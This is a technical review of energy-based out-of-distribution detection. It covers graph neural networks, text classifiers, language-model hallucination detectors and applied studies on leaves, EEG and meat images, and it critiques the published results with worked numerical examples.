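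Suppose A and B are familiar nodes, C and D are outliers, and the edges form the chain A–B–C–D. In the first round, B keeps half of its score of 4 and adds half of its neighbors' average, (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, which gives 5.75. The last column shows the result for the chain A–D–B–C, where every edge joins a familiar node to an outlier.

| Node | Start | A–B–C–D, round 1 | A–B–C–D, round 2 | A–D–B–C, round 2 |
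|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 10 | 7.00 | 6.38 | 4.75 |
| B (familiar) | 4 | 5.75 | 5.56 | 3.88 |
| C (outlier) | 5 | 3.75 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
| D (outlier) | 1 | 3.00 | 3.38 | 4.25 |
| AUROC | 75% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the first chain, mixing corrects the ranking of B and C. In the second, it pushes B below both outliers.

More rounds don't always improve detection. As the number of rounds grows, all four scores in the first chain approach 4.83, the average of the starting scores weighted by each node's number of neighbors. Wu and colleagues found that detection improved over the first few rounds and then got worse as they increased the number of rounds towards 64.

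### Experiments with and without margins

Wu and colleagues tested GNNSafe with a two-layer GCN. For Cora, they made outliers by generating a random graph, altering the features, or leaving some topics out of training. For Coauthor, a network of computer scientists, the table shows only the test with left-out classes. For Twitch, a set of regional networks of game streamers, they trained on the German network and used the Spanish, French and Russian ones as outliers. For Arxiv, a citation network, they trained on papers from before 2015 and used papers from 2018 to 2020 as outliers.

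GNNSafe++ adds the energy-margin loss, applied to the mixed energies, and needs auxiliary outliers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe | Energy with margins | GNNSafe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random graph | 70.90% | 71.73% | 87.52% | 75.88% | 90.62% |
| Cora, altered features | 85.39% | 86.15% | 93.44% | 88.15% | 95.56% |
| Cora, left-out topics | 91.36% | 91.40% | 92.80% | 91.36% | 92.75% |
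| Coauthor, left-out classes | 94.88% | 95.87% | 97.23% | 96.23% | 97.89% |
| Twitch | 33.59% | 51.24% | 66.82% | 84.50% | 95.36% |
| Arxiv | 63.91% | 64.20% | 71.06% | 71.56% | 74.77% |

Except on Twitch, plain energy is at most one point better than the MSP, so most of GNNSafe's advantage comes from mixing. On Cora's left-out topics, energy has a worse FPR95 than the MSP before mixing (41.08% against 34.99%), and mixing lowers it to 30.83%.

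The margins mattered most on Twitch, where the auxiliary outliers were streamers from yet another region. GNNSafe still ranked Spanish streamers no better than chance (49.07%) until the margins were added, which raised the figure to 94.54%. The margins did not improve results on Cora's left-out topics.

Energy's large lead over the MSP on Twitch is hard to interpret. The task has only two classes (whether or not someone streams mature content), so the two scores would rank nodes identically if the logits had a constant sum. Variation in that sum could explain the lead, but so could differences between the networks that produced the scores, which had different accuracies. When Chen and colleagues repeated the Twitch test, the MSP averaged 57.0%, more than 23 points higher than in Wu and colleagues' results, and energy averaged 67.1%.

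### When mixing helps and when it hurts

In a simple model, mixing narrows the average energy gap between familiar nodes and outliers, whereas Wu and colleagues suggest that it amplifies the gap. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average scores, and let h be the share of a node's neighbors that share its status as familiar or outlier. If a neighbor's expected score depends only on its status, a familiar node's neighbors average (1 − h)Δ less than familiar nodes as a whole, and an outlier's neighbors average (1 − h)Δ more than outliers as a whole. With α = 0.5, half of each difference enters the new scores, so the gap shrinks from Δ to hΔ, which suggests that mixing works in some other way.

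The gap can't grow in this model, but the scatter within each group shrinks. If every node has four neighbors and the scores vary independently around their group averages, one round reduces the standard deviation to √(0.25 + 0.25/4), or 56% of its original value. The groups become easier to separate if three of the four neighbors share the node's status, because the gap shrinks only to 75% of its original size, and harder to separate if only two do, because it shrinks to 50%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a GCN has already mixed the features of neighboring nodes and their errors are not independent.

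In many graphs, neighboring nodes usually belong to the same class, a property known as homophily. Song and Wang (2022), in *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes*, prove that if every class is either entirely in-distribution or entirely out-of-distribution, neighbors in these graphs usually share that status too. For example, if 80% of citations join papers on the same topic, at least 80% join papers that are both in-distribution or both out-of-distribution.

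They also removed edges from Cora and measured how well the entropy of a GCN's predictions detected outliers. Removing the edges between familiar nodes and outliers improved detection, but also removing the edges within either group made it much worse. The experiment involved mixing features inside the network, but the same reasoning applies to mixing scores.

The OOD benchmarks may favor mixing. Wu and colleagues' random-graph outliers and foreign streamers belong to separate graphs, so no edge joins them to a familiar node. On Cora, mixing raised AUROC by 15.8 points for the random graph but by only 1.4 points for left-out topics, whose nodes can share edges with familiar ones. *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* criticizes earlier benchmarks for choosing outliers at random and ignoring how nodes interact. It uses epidemic models to simulate how outlier status spreads from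 a node to its neighbors.

Chen and colleagues tested GNNSafe on three heterophilic graphs, in which neighbors often belong to different classes. Mixing neighbors' scores lowered energy's average AUROC from 70.01% to 55.23%. The biggest drop, from 91.94% to 34.36%, was for structural outliers on a network called Chameleon. In Wu and colleagues' recipe, these outliers form a separate graph, so they are never neighbors of ordinary nodes. The drop therefore doesn't fit the usual explanation, which is that neighbors also differ in whether they are outliers. When the outliers on Chameleon were instead nodes from left-out classes, which can share edges with ordinary nodes, the drop was much smaller, from 59.92% to 52.18%.

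Uneven numbers of neighbors could explain this, because a node with many neighbors passes its score to all of them. Suppose a familiar node with a score of 0 has three familiar neighbors that each score 8 and have no other links, while every outlier in a separate graph scores 5. Familiar nodes score higher than outliers in 75% of pairs, so AUROC is 75%. After one round, all four familiar nodes score 4 and the outliers still score 5, so AUROC falls to 0%. Nobody tested this explanation on Chameleon in the experiments described here, but a simple check would be to compare the scores of its best-connected nodes with those of its other nodes.

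Other methods change which nodes' scores mix. *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies when mixing helps and proposes GRASP, which adds edges before mixing. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), GRASP chooses training nodes known to be familiar for these edges, while another method, EDBD, gives more weight to edges between nodes with similar energies.

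### NODESafe: limiting extreme energies

Mixing also spreads mistakes. Suppose a logit shift raises C's score in the chain A–B–C–D from 5 to 25 without changing C's class probabilities. After one round of mixing, the outlier D scores 13 instead of 3, which is higher than either familiar node's score.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* addresses this problem with NODESafe, which adds two terms to the training loss. One penalizes variation between nodes in the length of the logit vector, and the other penalizes variation in the sum of the logits. The second term targets logit shifts directly, since the sum is K times the mean logit. NODESafe then applies GNNSafe's mixing unchanged.

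Giving all logit vectors the same length limits their energy, but the paper's upper limit on the negative energy is too low. For seven classes and a length of 10, its formula gives 5.73. The logits (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) have that length and a negative energy of 10.00. A correct limit for K classes is the length plus log K, which is 11.95 in this example.

The table compares FPR95s, with the GNNSafe results taken from Wu and colleagues' paper.

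| Test | GNNSafe | NODESafe | GNNSafe++ | NODESafe with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random graph | 73.15% | 25.63% | 53.51% | 23.34% |
| Cora, altered features | 38.92% | 23.08% | 27.73% | 14.73% |
| Cora, left-out topics | 30.83% | 29.41% | 34.08% | 22.52% |
| Twitch | 76.24% | 47.00% | 33.57% | 3.43% |
| Arxiv | 87.01% | 84.27% | 77.43% | 75.24% |

The improvement is large on the random graph and on Twitch. On Arxiv it is small with or without margins, and on left-out topics it is small only without margins. Although the Twitch average improved, NODESafe without margins made detection worse for Russian streamers, raising FPR95 from 43.95% to 90.24%.

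In an ablation, controlling the length mattered most. Averaged over the three Cora tests, FPR95 was 47.63% for GNNSafe, which has neither term, 32.07% with the length term alone and 26.04% with both. With the sum term alone, it rose to 77.55%. The paper suggests that this is because logit shifts are hard to control while the energy is unbounded. The formula may also contribute, because it divides the variance of the sums by their mean. Standard training tends to keep that mean near zero, which makes the term unstable, and a negative mean would make the term reward variation instead of penalizing it.

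### DeGEM: a likelihood without mixing

Chen and colleagues object both to mixing and to taking the energy from logits that weren't trained to model the data. Their method, DeGEM, uses separate networks to encode nodes and to assign energies. The encoder turns each node and its surroundings, up to five links away, into a vector. It learns from the class labels and from a contrastive task, telling real nodes from nodes whose features have been shuffled. The second network, the energy head, assigns an energy to each vector and trains by maximum likelihood, as JEM does, with 20 sampling steps per update.

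Sampling vectors avoids sampling whole neighborhoods, which are discrete and can be very large. The resulting density is over the encoder's vectors, so different neighborhoods with the same vector get the same energy. DeGEM uses this energy as the score, with no mixing afterwards. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Homophilic graphs | Heterophilic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.07% | 70.25% |
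| Energy | 86.46% | 70.01% |
| GNNSafe | 88.73% | 55.23% |
| DeGEM | 97.08% | 97.55% |

The ablation gives less clear support for modeling density than this apparently strong result. The next table gives AUROCs for Cora and averaged over four graphs, two of each kind.

| Version | Cora | Four graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from logits | 87.36% | 76.87% |
| Energy from logits, contrastive training | 83.13% | 73.90% |
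| Likelihood head | 69.11% | 72.24% |
| Likelihood head, contrastive training | 88.87% | 87.82% |
| The same with the multi-step encoder | 97.47% | 95.55% |
| Full DeGEM | 99.12% | 96.88% |

On its own, the likelihood head makes detection worse, much as JEM's likelihood did on images. It helps once contrastive training gives it better vectors. But on Cora, most of the improvement over plain energy comes from the multi-step encoder. Chen and colleagues don't report logit energy with that encoder, so the ablation can't show how much of DeGEM's final lead depends on likelihood training.

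### Results from 2026

Newer methods still use mixed energies. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) keeps GNNSafe's score but changes the training. Its method, TIDE, penalizes information that isn't needed to predict the label and tries to remove signals that come from the features alone or the links alone. On Cora, TIDE's average AUROC was 95.58%, compared with 93.35% for NODESafe and 91.20% for GNNSafe. On Twitch, it was 89.72%, compared with 66.33% for GNNSafe.

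Mixing also helps a better-trained network. When the network was trained with a simpler version of TIDE, which has only the penalty on unneeded information, mixing raised its AUROC from 86.90% to 95.18% on Cora, but only from 70.59% to 73.50% on Twitch.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to lower entropy, arguing that more certain predictions give familiar nodes lower energy. But negative energy equals the probability-weighted average of the logits plus the entropy, so lower entropy alone would raise the energy. The energy falls only if that weighted average rises by more than the entropy drops.

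Their reruns also show that the rankings are unstable. On Pubmed, another citation network, NODESafe had a lower AUROC than GNNSafe (91.08% versus 93.82%), although the NODESafe paper reports the opposite. Against the random graph on Cora, DeGEM reached 92.02%, below both TIDE's 95.15% and the 99.93% that Chen and colleagues reported for DeGEM. DeGEM still scored higher than TIDE on altered features, with 98.66% versus 97.88% on Cora and 99.63% versus 97.44% on Pubmed.

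Researchers have also applied mixing to hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. In one comparison from *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026), GNNSafe beat the MSP by 2.0 points of AUROC on left-out classes and 2.9 on altered features. On altered structure, where GNNSafe had made some of its largest gains on ordinary graphs, its AUROC was 62.57%, only 1.5 points above the MSP's.

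## Energy scores for text classifiers and language models

A text classifier has the same kind of last layer as an image classifier, so the energy formula applies unchanged. A language model that writes text also ends in a softmax, but its classes are all the possible next tokens (words or word fragments). It computes new logits for each token, so the energy varies within a single answer. A detector may also aim to flag either unfamiliar prompts or false answers.

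### Requests with an unknown intent

Dialogue systems sort requests into intents, such as raising a credit limit. In *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021) used energy to detect requests that fit none of the known intents. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on two datasets. CLINC150 has 150 intents and a separate set of requests outside all of them. SNIPS has seven intents, and they held back two as unknown. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, averaged over five runs.

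| Score | CLINC150 | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.5% / 16.4% | 95.1% / 37.0% |
| Energy | 96.7% / 14.3% | 94.4% / 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.9% / 11.8% | 97.9% / 8.8% |
| Energy with margins, generated outliers | 97.3% / 11.4% | 98.9% / 3.9% |

Energy is slightly better than the MSP on CLINC150 but worse on SNIPS, where its FPR95 is almost 13 points higher. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that SNIPS is too easy for energy to show an advantage, but that doesn't explain why energy does worse.

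The last row uses energy-margin fine-tuning with outliers made from the training requests. The method, GOT, finds the words most closely tied to an intent and replaces them with words that fit the sentence but are unlikely under any known intent. For example, "How much did I spend this week" becomes a question about how much the user drank or lost. Some replacements leave the intent unchanged, such as changing "benefits" to "services" in a question about insurance, so GOT gives less weight to outliers that seem to harm the classifier.

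Using ordinary Wikipedia sentences as outliers worsened energy's FPR95 on CLINC150 from 14.3% to 17.0%. Energy margins ideally teach a network to tell its training data from the chosen outliers, but requests to a voice assistant look nothing like encyclopedia text, whether or not their intent is known.

On CLINC150, the generated outliers improved the MSP more than the energy score. Fine-tuning the classifier towards uniform probabilities on these outliers raised the MSP's AUROC from 95.5% to 97.2% and lowered its FPR95 from 16.4% to 11.8%. The MSP then nearly matched the tuned energy score, so the choice of outliers mattered more than the choice of score.

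### Classifiers of computer code

In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui (2021) trained networks to sort C programs into 104 classes by what they do. The OOD programs came from another collection, Project CodeNet. Averaged over four networks, the AUROC was 17.7% for the MSP, 48.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, 78.7% for energy and 98.9% for energy after margin fine-tuning.

Both of energy's apparent successes need qualifying. An AUROC of 17.7% means that the MSP was higher for the OOD program in about 82% of pairs. Either the networks were more confident about unfamiliar programs, or the score had the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would give 82.3%, better than untuned energy. The fine-tuned result is also less general than it looks. Bui drew the training and test outliers at random from the same sample of CodeNet, so a network could score well by learning to recognize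 programs from that sample.

Bui also applied the tuned energy to a second task, predicting the name of a Java method from its code, with ordinary test data from other software projects. The chosen threshold marked 64% of the test methods as OOD. Leaving them out raised the F1 score, which measures how well the predicted names match the real ones, from 39.86% to 74.38%, while leaving out a random 64% gave 44.34%. The starting figure is in doubt because the paper elsewhere gives 47.01% for this network. The energy therefore picked out methods that the network named badly, which is useful even if those methods are not rare.

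### Benchmarks on fine-tuned transformers

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compared eight scores on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs, and each of the last two rows averages six combinations. The nearest-neighbor score measures the distance from a text's features to those of training texts.

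| Familiar texts | Texts to reject | Classes | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbor | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Headlines on other topics | 7 | 74.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| News headlines | Tweets | 7 | 74.8% | 84.8% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| News headlines | Sentences from film reviews | 7 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Posts on other topics | 4 or 5 | 93.0% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
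| Reviews, good or bad | Reviews from other sources | 2 | 81.9% | 81.3% | 92.3% | 91.2% |

Baran and colleagues conclude that energy beats the MSP when the topic changes (semantic shift) but not when only the source or style changes (background shift). But all their tests of background shift used classifiers with two classes. With two classes and a constant sum of logits, energy and the MSP rank inputs identically, whatever the kind of shift. The near-tie in the last row may therefore come from the number of classes rather than the kind of shift. Testing a change of style on a classifier with more classes would distinguish these explanations.

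Distances between features beat both logit scores in every row. Baran and colleagues also tested nonsense headlines, which they built by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. Such strings almost never occur in real news, so their true density should be very low, but energy separated them from real headlines with an AUROC of only 60.1%. The nearest-neighbor score did little better, at 67.6%. The features seem to depend mostly on which words a text contains, not on their order.

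In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured the scores after each epoch (pass through the training data). The table gives single-run AUROCs for RoBERTa fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

| Familiar texts and texts to reject | Epochs | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentences from news and Wikipedia | 1 | 75.7% | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| | 10 | 83.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
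| News headlines, headlines on other topics | 1 | 73.9% | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| | 10 | 84.4% | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Film reviews, sentences from other film reviews | 1 | 69.9% | 67.5% | 89.4% |
| | 10 | 78.1% | 79.4% | 86.5% |

In the first two tests, energy's lead over the MSP shrinks from 9.2 and 7.1 points after one epoch to about two points after ten, mainly because the MSP improves. The third test again has two classes, and after ten epochs energy and the MSP have the same FPR95, 81.3%.

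Feature distances also work before any fine-tuning, when there is no trained classifier to compute an energy from. With the original RoBERTa features, the nearest-neighbor score detected the news and Wikipedia sentences perfectly. Its AUROC was only 81.6% on headlines from the same newspaper, because the original features do not separate the topics well.

*E-LANG* (2022) uses energy to decide whether a small language model can handle an input or should pass it to a larger one. It repeats the argument that energy follows input density and the MSP does not. But routing should depend on whether the small model will be right, and common inputs can still be hard for it.

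### Energy at each token

A language model reads the text so far, x_1 ... x_{t−1}, and computes a logit z_t(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The energy at that position is

E_t = −log Σ_v exp(z_t(v))

The input here is the text so far, and the sum runs over all candidates for the next token. The energy at that position is therefore the same whichever token the model picks. After "The capital of France is", the tokens "Paris" and "Lyon" have different logits and probabilities, but E_t is the same for both. A wrong token can affect the energy only at later positions.

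Some methods therefore use the logit of the chosen token, z_t(x_t), and call its negative an energy. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) defines such a score alongside the ordinary log-probability for ranking scientific hypotheses. The two are related by

z_t(x_t) = log p(x_t | earlier text) − E_t

so the raw logit is the log-probability plus the negative energy. For example, two tokens that both have probability 0.9 have raw logits of 19.9 and 24.9 if their negative energies are 20 and 25.

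A score for a whole answer also requires a way to combine the tokens. *D²HScore* (2025) includes an energy baseline that averages E_t over all tokens, with a temperature of 0.7. Averaging can hide one bad token in a long answer:

| Answer | Negative energy at each token | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 21, 12, 20, 22 | 19.0 | 12 |
| B | 17, 18, 18, 17, 18 | 17.6 | 17 |

A scores better on the average, and B scores better on the lowest value. The lowest value can mislead, because it may come from a comma that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Scoring only the words that state the answer avoids this problem but requires locating those words first.

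### The probability of the prompt

The claim that energy can stand in for input density would matter if it were true, because a classifier provides no density of its inputs. For a language model, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens already gives a normalized probability for the whole text, and next-token training fits exactly this quantity.

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) computes two separate averages from these probabilities. The average log-probability of the prompt's tokens measures how typical the prompt is of the model's language, and that of the answer's tokens, given the prompt, measures how confident the model is in the answer. One can be high when the other is low. For example, a request to copy a random string is an unusual prompt with an easy answer. The model can also confidently give a popular wrong answer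 to a common question, an error that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar prompts would miss.

Energy has no comparable basis in training. Suppose we add a number c_t, which may depend on all the earlier text, to every logit at position t. This lowers E_t by c_t, but the next-token probabilities and the cross-entropy stay the same because c_t cancels in the softmax, as it does in a classifier.

### A penalty that pushes energy towards zero

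Some developers add a penalty on the square of the log-sum-exp, often called z-loss, to keep the logits from drifting during training. The loss at each token becomes

loss = −log p(x_t | earlier text) + c · E_t²

where c is a small positive number. If c is 0.0001 and the negative energy is 20, the penalty is only 0.04. But cross-entropy puts up no resistance to a logit shift, so in an ideal network even a tiny penalty would bring the energy to exactly zero on all training text, common or rare.

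This penalty sets the level of the logits in a way that is useless for detecting unfamiliar text by density. If E_t is zero everywhere, each raw logit equals the token's log-probability, so scores based on raw logits add no information to the probabilities. A real network won't reach exactly zero, and the penalty doesn't directly constrain the energy on unfamiliar text. The energy there could move up or down, so its distance from zero might be a better signal than its sign. Testing this would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the penalty. Until someone runs that test, a result for energy on one language model may not carry over to another with a different training recipe.

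### LogTokU: logits as evidence

When asked to name an American president, LLaMA-2 gave its most likely first word, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377, because other presidents were also good answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that probabilities can't distinguish this case from one where the model lacks relevant knowledge. They interpret high logits for several tokens as a sign that there are several correct answers, and low logits for all tokens as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

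Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits as amounts of evidence. One part of the score, meant to measure missing knowledge, simplifies to

EU = 1 / (1 + average of the K largest logits)

The other part, AU, measures how evenly the evidence is spread. A token's reliability is 1 / (AU · EU), and an answer's reliability is the average over its least reliable tokens.

The paper's logit vectors (20, 18) and (30, 28) differ by a shift of 10, and both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With K = 2, EU falls from 0.050 for the first vector to 0.033 for the second, and the reliability rises from about 29 to 44.

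Ma, Chen and colleagues accept that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they argue that cross-entropy still constrains the level of the logits during training. They rewrite the loss as a sum of terms, one of which penalizes large logits. This can't add a constraint, because the sum is still the cross-entropy and the other terms cancel any change a shift makes to that one. Any constraint must come from elsewhere, such as the optimizer.

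They tested the method on the TruthfulQA questions and counted an answer as correct if an automatic measure rated it similar enough to a reference answer. Semantic entropy, one of the baselines, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. The table gives AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Probability | Entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
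|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 61.39% | 64.30% | 49.20% | 71.78% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 68.38% | 72.53% | 53.71% | 79.78% |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 64.78% | 66.50% | 53.98% | 73.63% |
| LLaMA-3, 70 billion | 61.15% | 63.96% | 62.91% | 69.67% |

LogTokU leads on all of them, but its advantage may not come from the level of the logits, because it also weighs the candidate tokens differently. It treats logits of 20 and 18 as nearly equal evidence, while the softmax makes one token about seven times as likely as the other. Shifting the logits to the same log-sum-exp at every position and recomputing the score would show how much the level contributes. The method would fail on a model trained to have zero energy, because the logits would be log-probabilities, which are never positive, and there would be no evidence to count.

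*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to models whose logits are hidden. A proxy model reproduces the black-box model's answer, and the method treats the proxy's logits as evidence. Adding the same constant to all of the black-box model's logits would not change its text, so any information in the overall level of the proxy's logits must come from the proxy itself.

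### Semantic Energy: when every sample agrees

Semantic entropy fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer, because all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. They keep the grouping but score each group by the raw logits of its tokens, averaged over each answer. The table gives AUROCs for CSQA, a set of questions in Chinese, and TriviaQA, a set in English.

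| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

Semantic entropy is always zero for unanimous answers, so its AUROC is exactly 50% and any score related to correctness would beat it. It was the only baseline, and the average log-probability of the tokens is an obvious omission. Since a raw logit is the log-probability plus the negative energy, the improvement could come entirely from the log-probability.

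The formula also depends on how many samples agree, because it adds up the scores of the answers in a group but divides by the total number of samples. If the raw logits average 20, a group with all five samples has an energy of −20 and a group with three has −12. Larger groups therefore look more reliable, as they do with semantic entropy. This can't affect the last column, where every group contains all the samples.

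Ma, Pan and colleagues are more cautious about theory than most who write about energy scores. They note that cross-entropy doesn't fully determine the logits, which resemble energies only because of initialization and regularization. They suggest that better uncertainty estimates may require a different training loss.

### Spilled energy

Minut and colleagues (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare energies from consecutive steps. If log-sum-exp really were the log density of the text so far, the logit of the chosen token would be the log density of the text including that token. The next step's log-sum-exp would measure the same thing, so the two numbers should match:

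z_t(x_t) = −E_{t+1}

Spilled energy is the mismatch between the chosen token's logit and the negative energy at the next step. If the logit is 18.0 and the negative energy is 17.2, they differ by 0.8.

A logit shift could remove this mismatch without changing any prediction. Shifting the logits at each step until the two sides agree gives

−E_{t+1} = −E_t + log p(x_t | earlier text)

Up to a constant, the negative energy then equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which is the log-probability of the text so far. Only one pattern of shifts, up to that constant, makes the negative energy a correct log density, and next-token training does not push the model toward it. The spilled energy measures how the model departs from this pattern. It may still correlate with errors, but a consistent model would not necessarily make fewer of them.

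The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate they leave spilled energy in their own math* reports that the spilled-energy method averaged 77.49% on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, compared with 65.56% for trained classifiers and 63.44% for logit confidence. Asking the model whether its own answer was correct scored about 55%, barely better than chance. The trained classifiers did almost no better than chance on new datasets. On LLaMA-3, instruction tuning raised the spilled-energy result from 68.7% to 73.2%.

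These figures depend on first locating the exact answer. The conference slides for *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* report that the minimum over the answer's tokens worked better than the average, the maximum or the last token. They also report that punctuation and words at the start of sentences caused false alarms.

### Detectors that a logit shift can't change

Other work from 2026 uses only the next-token probabilities. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy at each token, compare its average and maximum with a reference distribution, and combine the two comparisons into one score. Over eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score performed best among methods that need one pass and no access to the model's internals. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable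 from that of methods that sample many answers. *HALT* (2026) builds its detector on the log-probabilities of up to twenty tokens at each step, which it treats as a time series.

Both stay the same when a constant is added to every logit, so their results don't depend on the overall level of the logits. Comparing them with LogTokU, Semantic Energy and spilled energy on the same answers would show whether that level adds useful information. The comparison should also include average log-probability and use the same answer tokens for every score, because the choice of tokens alone can change which method performs best.

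## Applied studies, and abstention when ordinary errors count

Many practical classifiers learn from narrow data, such as images of one crop's leaves or recordings from one kind of device. They can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they also make mistakes on familiar ones, and a system that abstains should ideally catch both kinds of error.

### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests energy on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet learned to classify the leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The OOD sets were photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The last three methods in the table also used 1,600 outlier photographs of other objects in training. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95.

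| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% / 100% | 77.5% / 94.2% | 41.5% / 100% |
| Energy | 51.6% / 99.5% | 77.7% / 95.6% | 40.4% / 99.6% |
| Separate sigmoid for each class | 75.1% / 90.4% | 84.4% / 66.0% | 79.4% / 74.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3% / 55.1% | 93.3% / 27.6% | 82.6% / 84.7% |
| Energy margins | 93.8% / 30.6% | 94.2% / 23.1% | 95.2% / 21.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.9% / 0.1% |

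Untuned energy is at most 3.4 points better than the MSP in AUROC and is slightly worse on flowers, though the paper calls it a "meaningful improvement". Both scores rank a flower as more familiar than an apple leaf in most pairs. The same network's features do separate flowers from apple leaves: the distance to the five nearest training images has an AUROC of 81% on flowers.

Fine-tuning with energy margins helps a great deal but lowers classification accuracy by 1.1 points. Setting the margins to the untuned network's median energies works only if the medians for familiar images and outliers differ. If they are equal, the ideal tuned energy is the same for every input, so the loss does not train the network to create a gap.

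The extra class can be compared fairly with energy margins and Outlier Exposure, because all three used the same 1,600 outliers and required knowing which images were outliers. The paper instead treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it had labeled outliers. The extra class did better than energy margins on every test set, and its near-perfect results suggest that a few outliers are enough to teach a network to tell apple leaves from general photographs. No test set contains leaves of other crops or apple leaves with a different disease, so the study can't show which method would catch those.

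### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to label two-second segments as normal or abnormal, using recordings from more than 2,300 people. They then altered the test recordings to imitate errors that could happen by accident, such as mixing up the electrodes or using the wrong filter. The table gives AUROCs for four of the changes at their most severe. The three changes of reference electrodes can't be ranked by severity, so the table shows only the bipolar one, which measures voltages between pairs of electrodes.

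| Change | MSP | Energy | Log density | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38.3% | 45.1% | 14.3% | 98.9% |
| All electrodes shuffled | 52.6% | 39.1% | 82.3% | 94.2% |
| Different reference electrodes | 75.2% | 62.1% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Slow activity removed | 44.6% | 68.4% | 36.7% | 87.2% |
| Fast activity removed | 51.1% | 53.6% | 1.6% | 99.0% |

Over all 15 versions of the changes, energy averaged 51.4% and the MSP 52.3%, both close to guessing. On a second dataset, where the task was to diagnose dementia, energy averaged 51.8% and the MSP 46.3%.

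The log density comes from a generative model trained on the same recordings without labels. It fails badly when a change makes the signal smoother, because the model gives smooth signals a high density. Completely flat segments got the highest density of all. SITN, which Bomatter and Gouk also helped to develop, runs the same model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether that noise looks like the Gaussian noise from which the model generates recordings. The generative model was very useful here, but its density was not a reliable score.

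The MSP and energy also gave different results. If the network has one logit for each of its two classes, the sum of the logits must have varied between recordings, because the two scores would rank recordings identically if it were constant. The random initial weights may explain this variation. With two classes, the gradients for the two weight vectors are exact opposites, so even the version of Adam that Bomatter and Gouk used leaves the sum of the vectors unchanged, apart from weight decay. With their settings, weight decay would shrink that sum by at most about 5% over the whole of training.

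Comparing each recording with an altered copy isolates the effect of the change. But the changes imitate technical faults, so the results don't show how well any score would detect an unfamiliar brain condition.

### Meat freshness

*Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) compares scores on several networks that sort images of meat into four classes. Energy and ODIN often had a higher AUROC than the MSP, but the best-performing score varied between networks.

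The study also varied the MSP threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 on familiar images and found that a threshold of 0.5 rejected only a few of them. With four classes, a threshold of 0.2 can't reject anything, because the MSP is always at least 0.25. The low rejection rate at 0.5 doesn't show whether the rejected images were the ones the network got wrong.

### Why energy accepts ambiguous inputs

Let r = 1 − MSP be the classifier's own estimate of the chance that its prediction is wrong. Since −E = f_max − log MSP,

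−E = f_max − log(1 − r)

A higher chance of error lowers the MSP and, at a given maximum logit, raises the negative energy. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the MSP ranks familiar inputs exactly by their chance of error, so no other score can rank them better.

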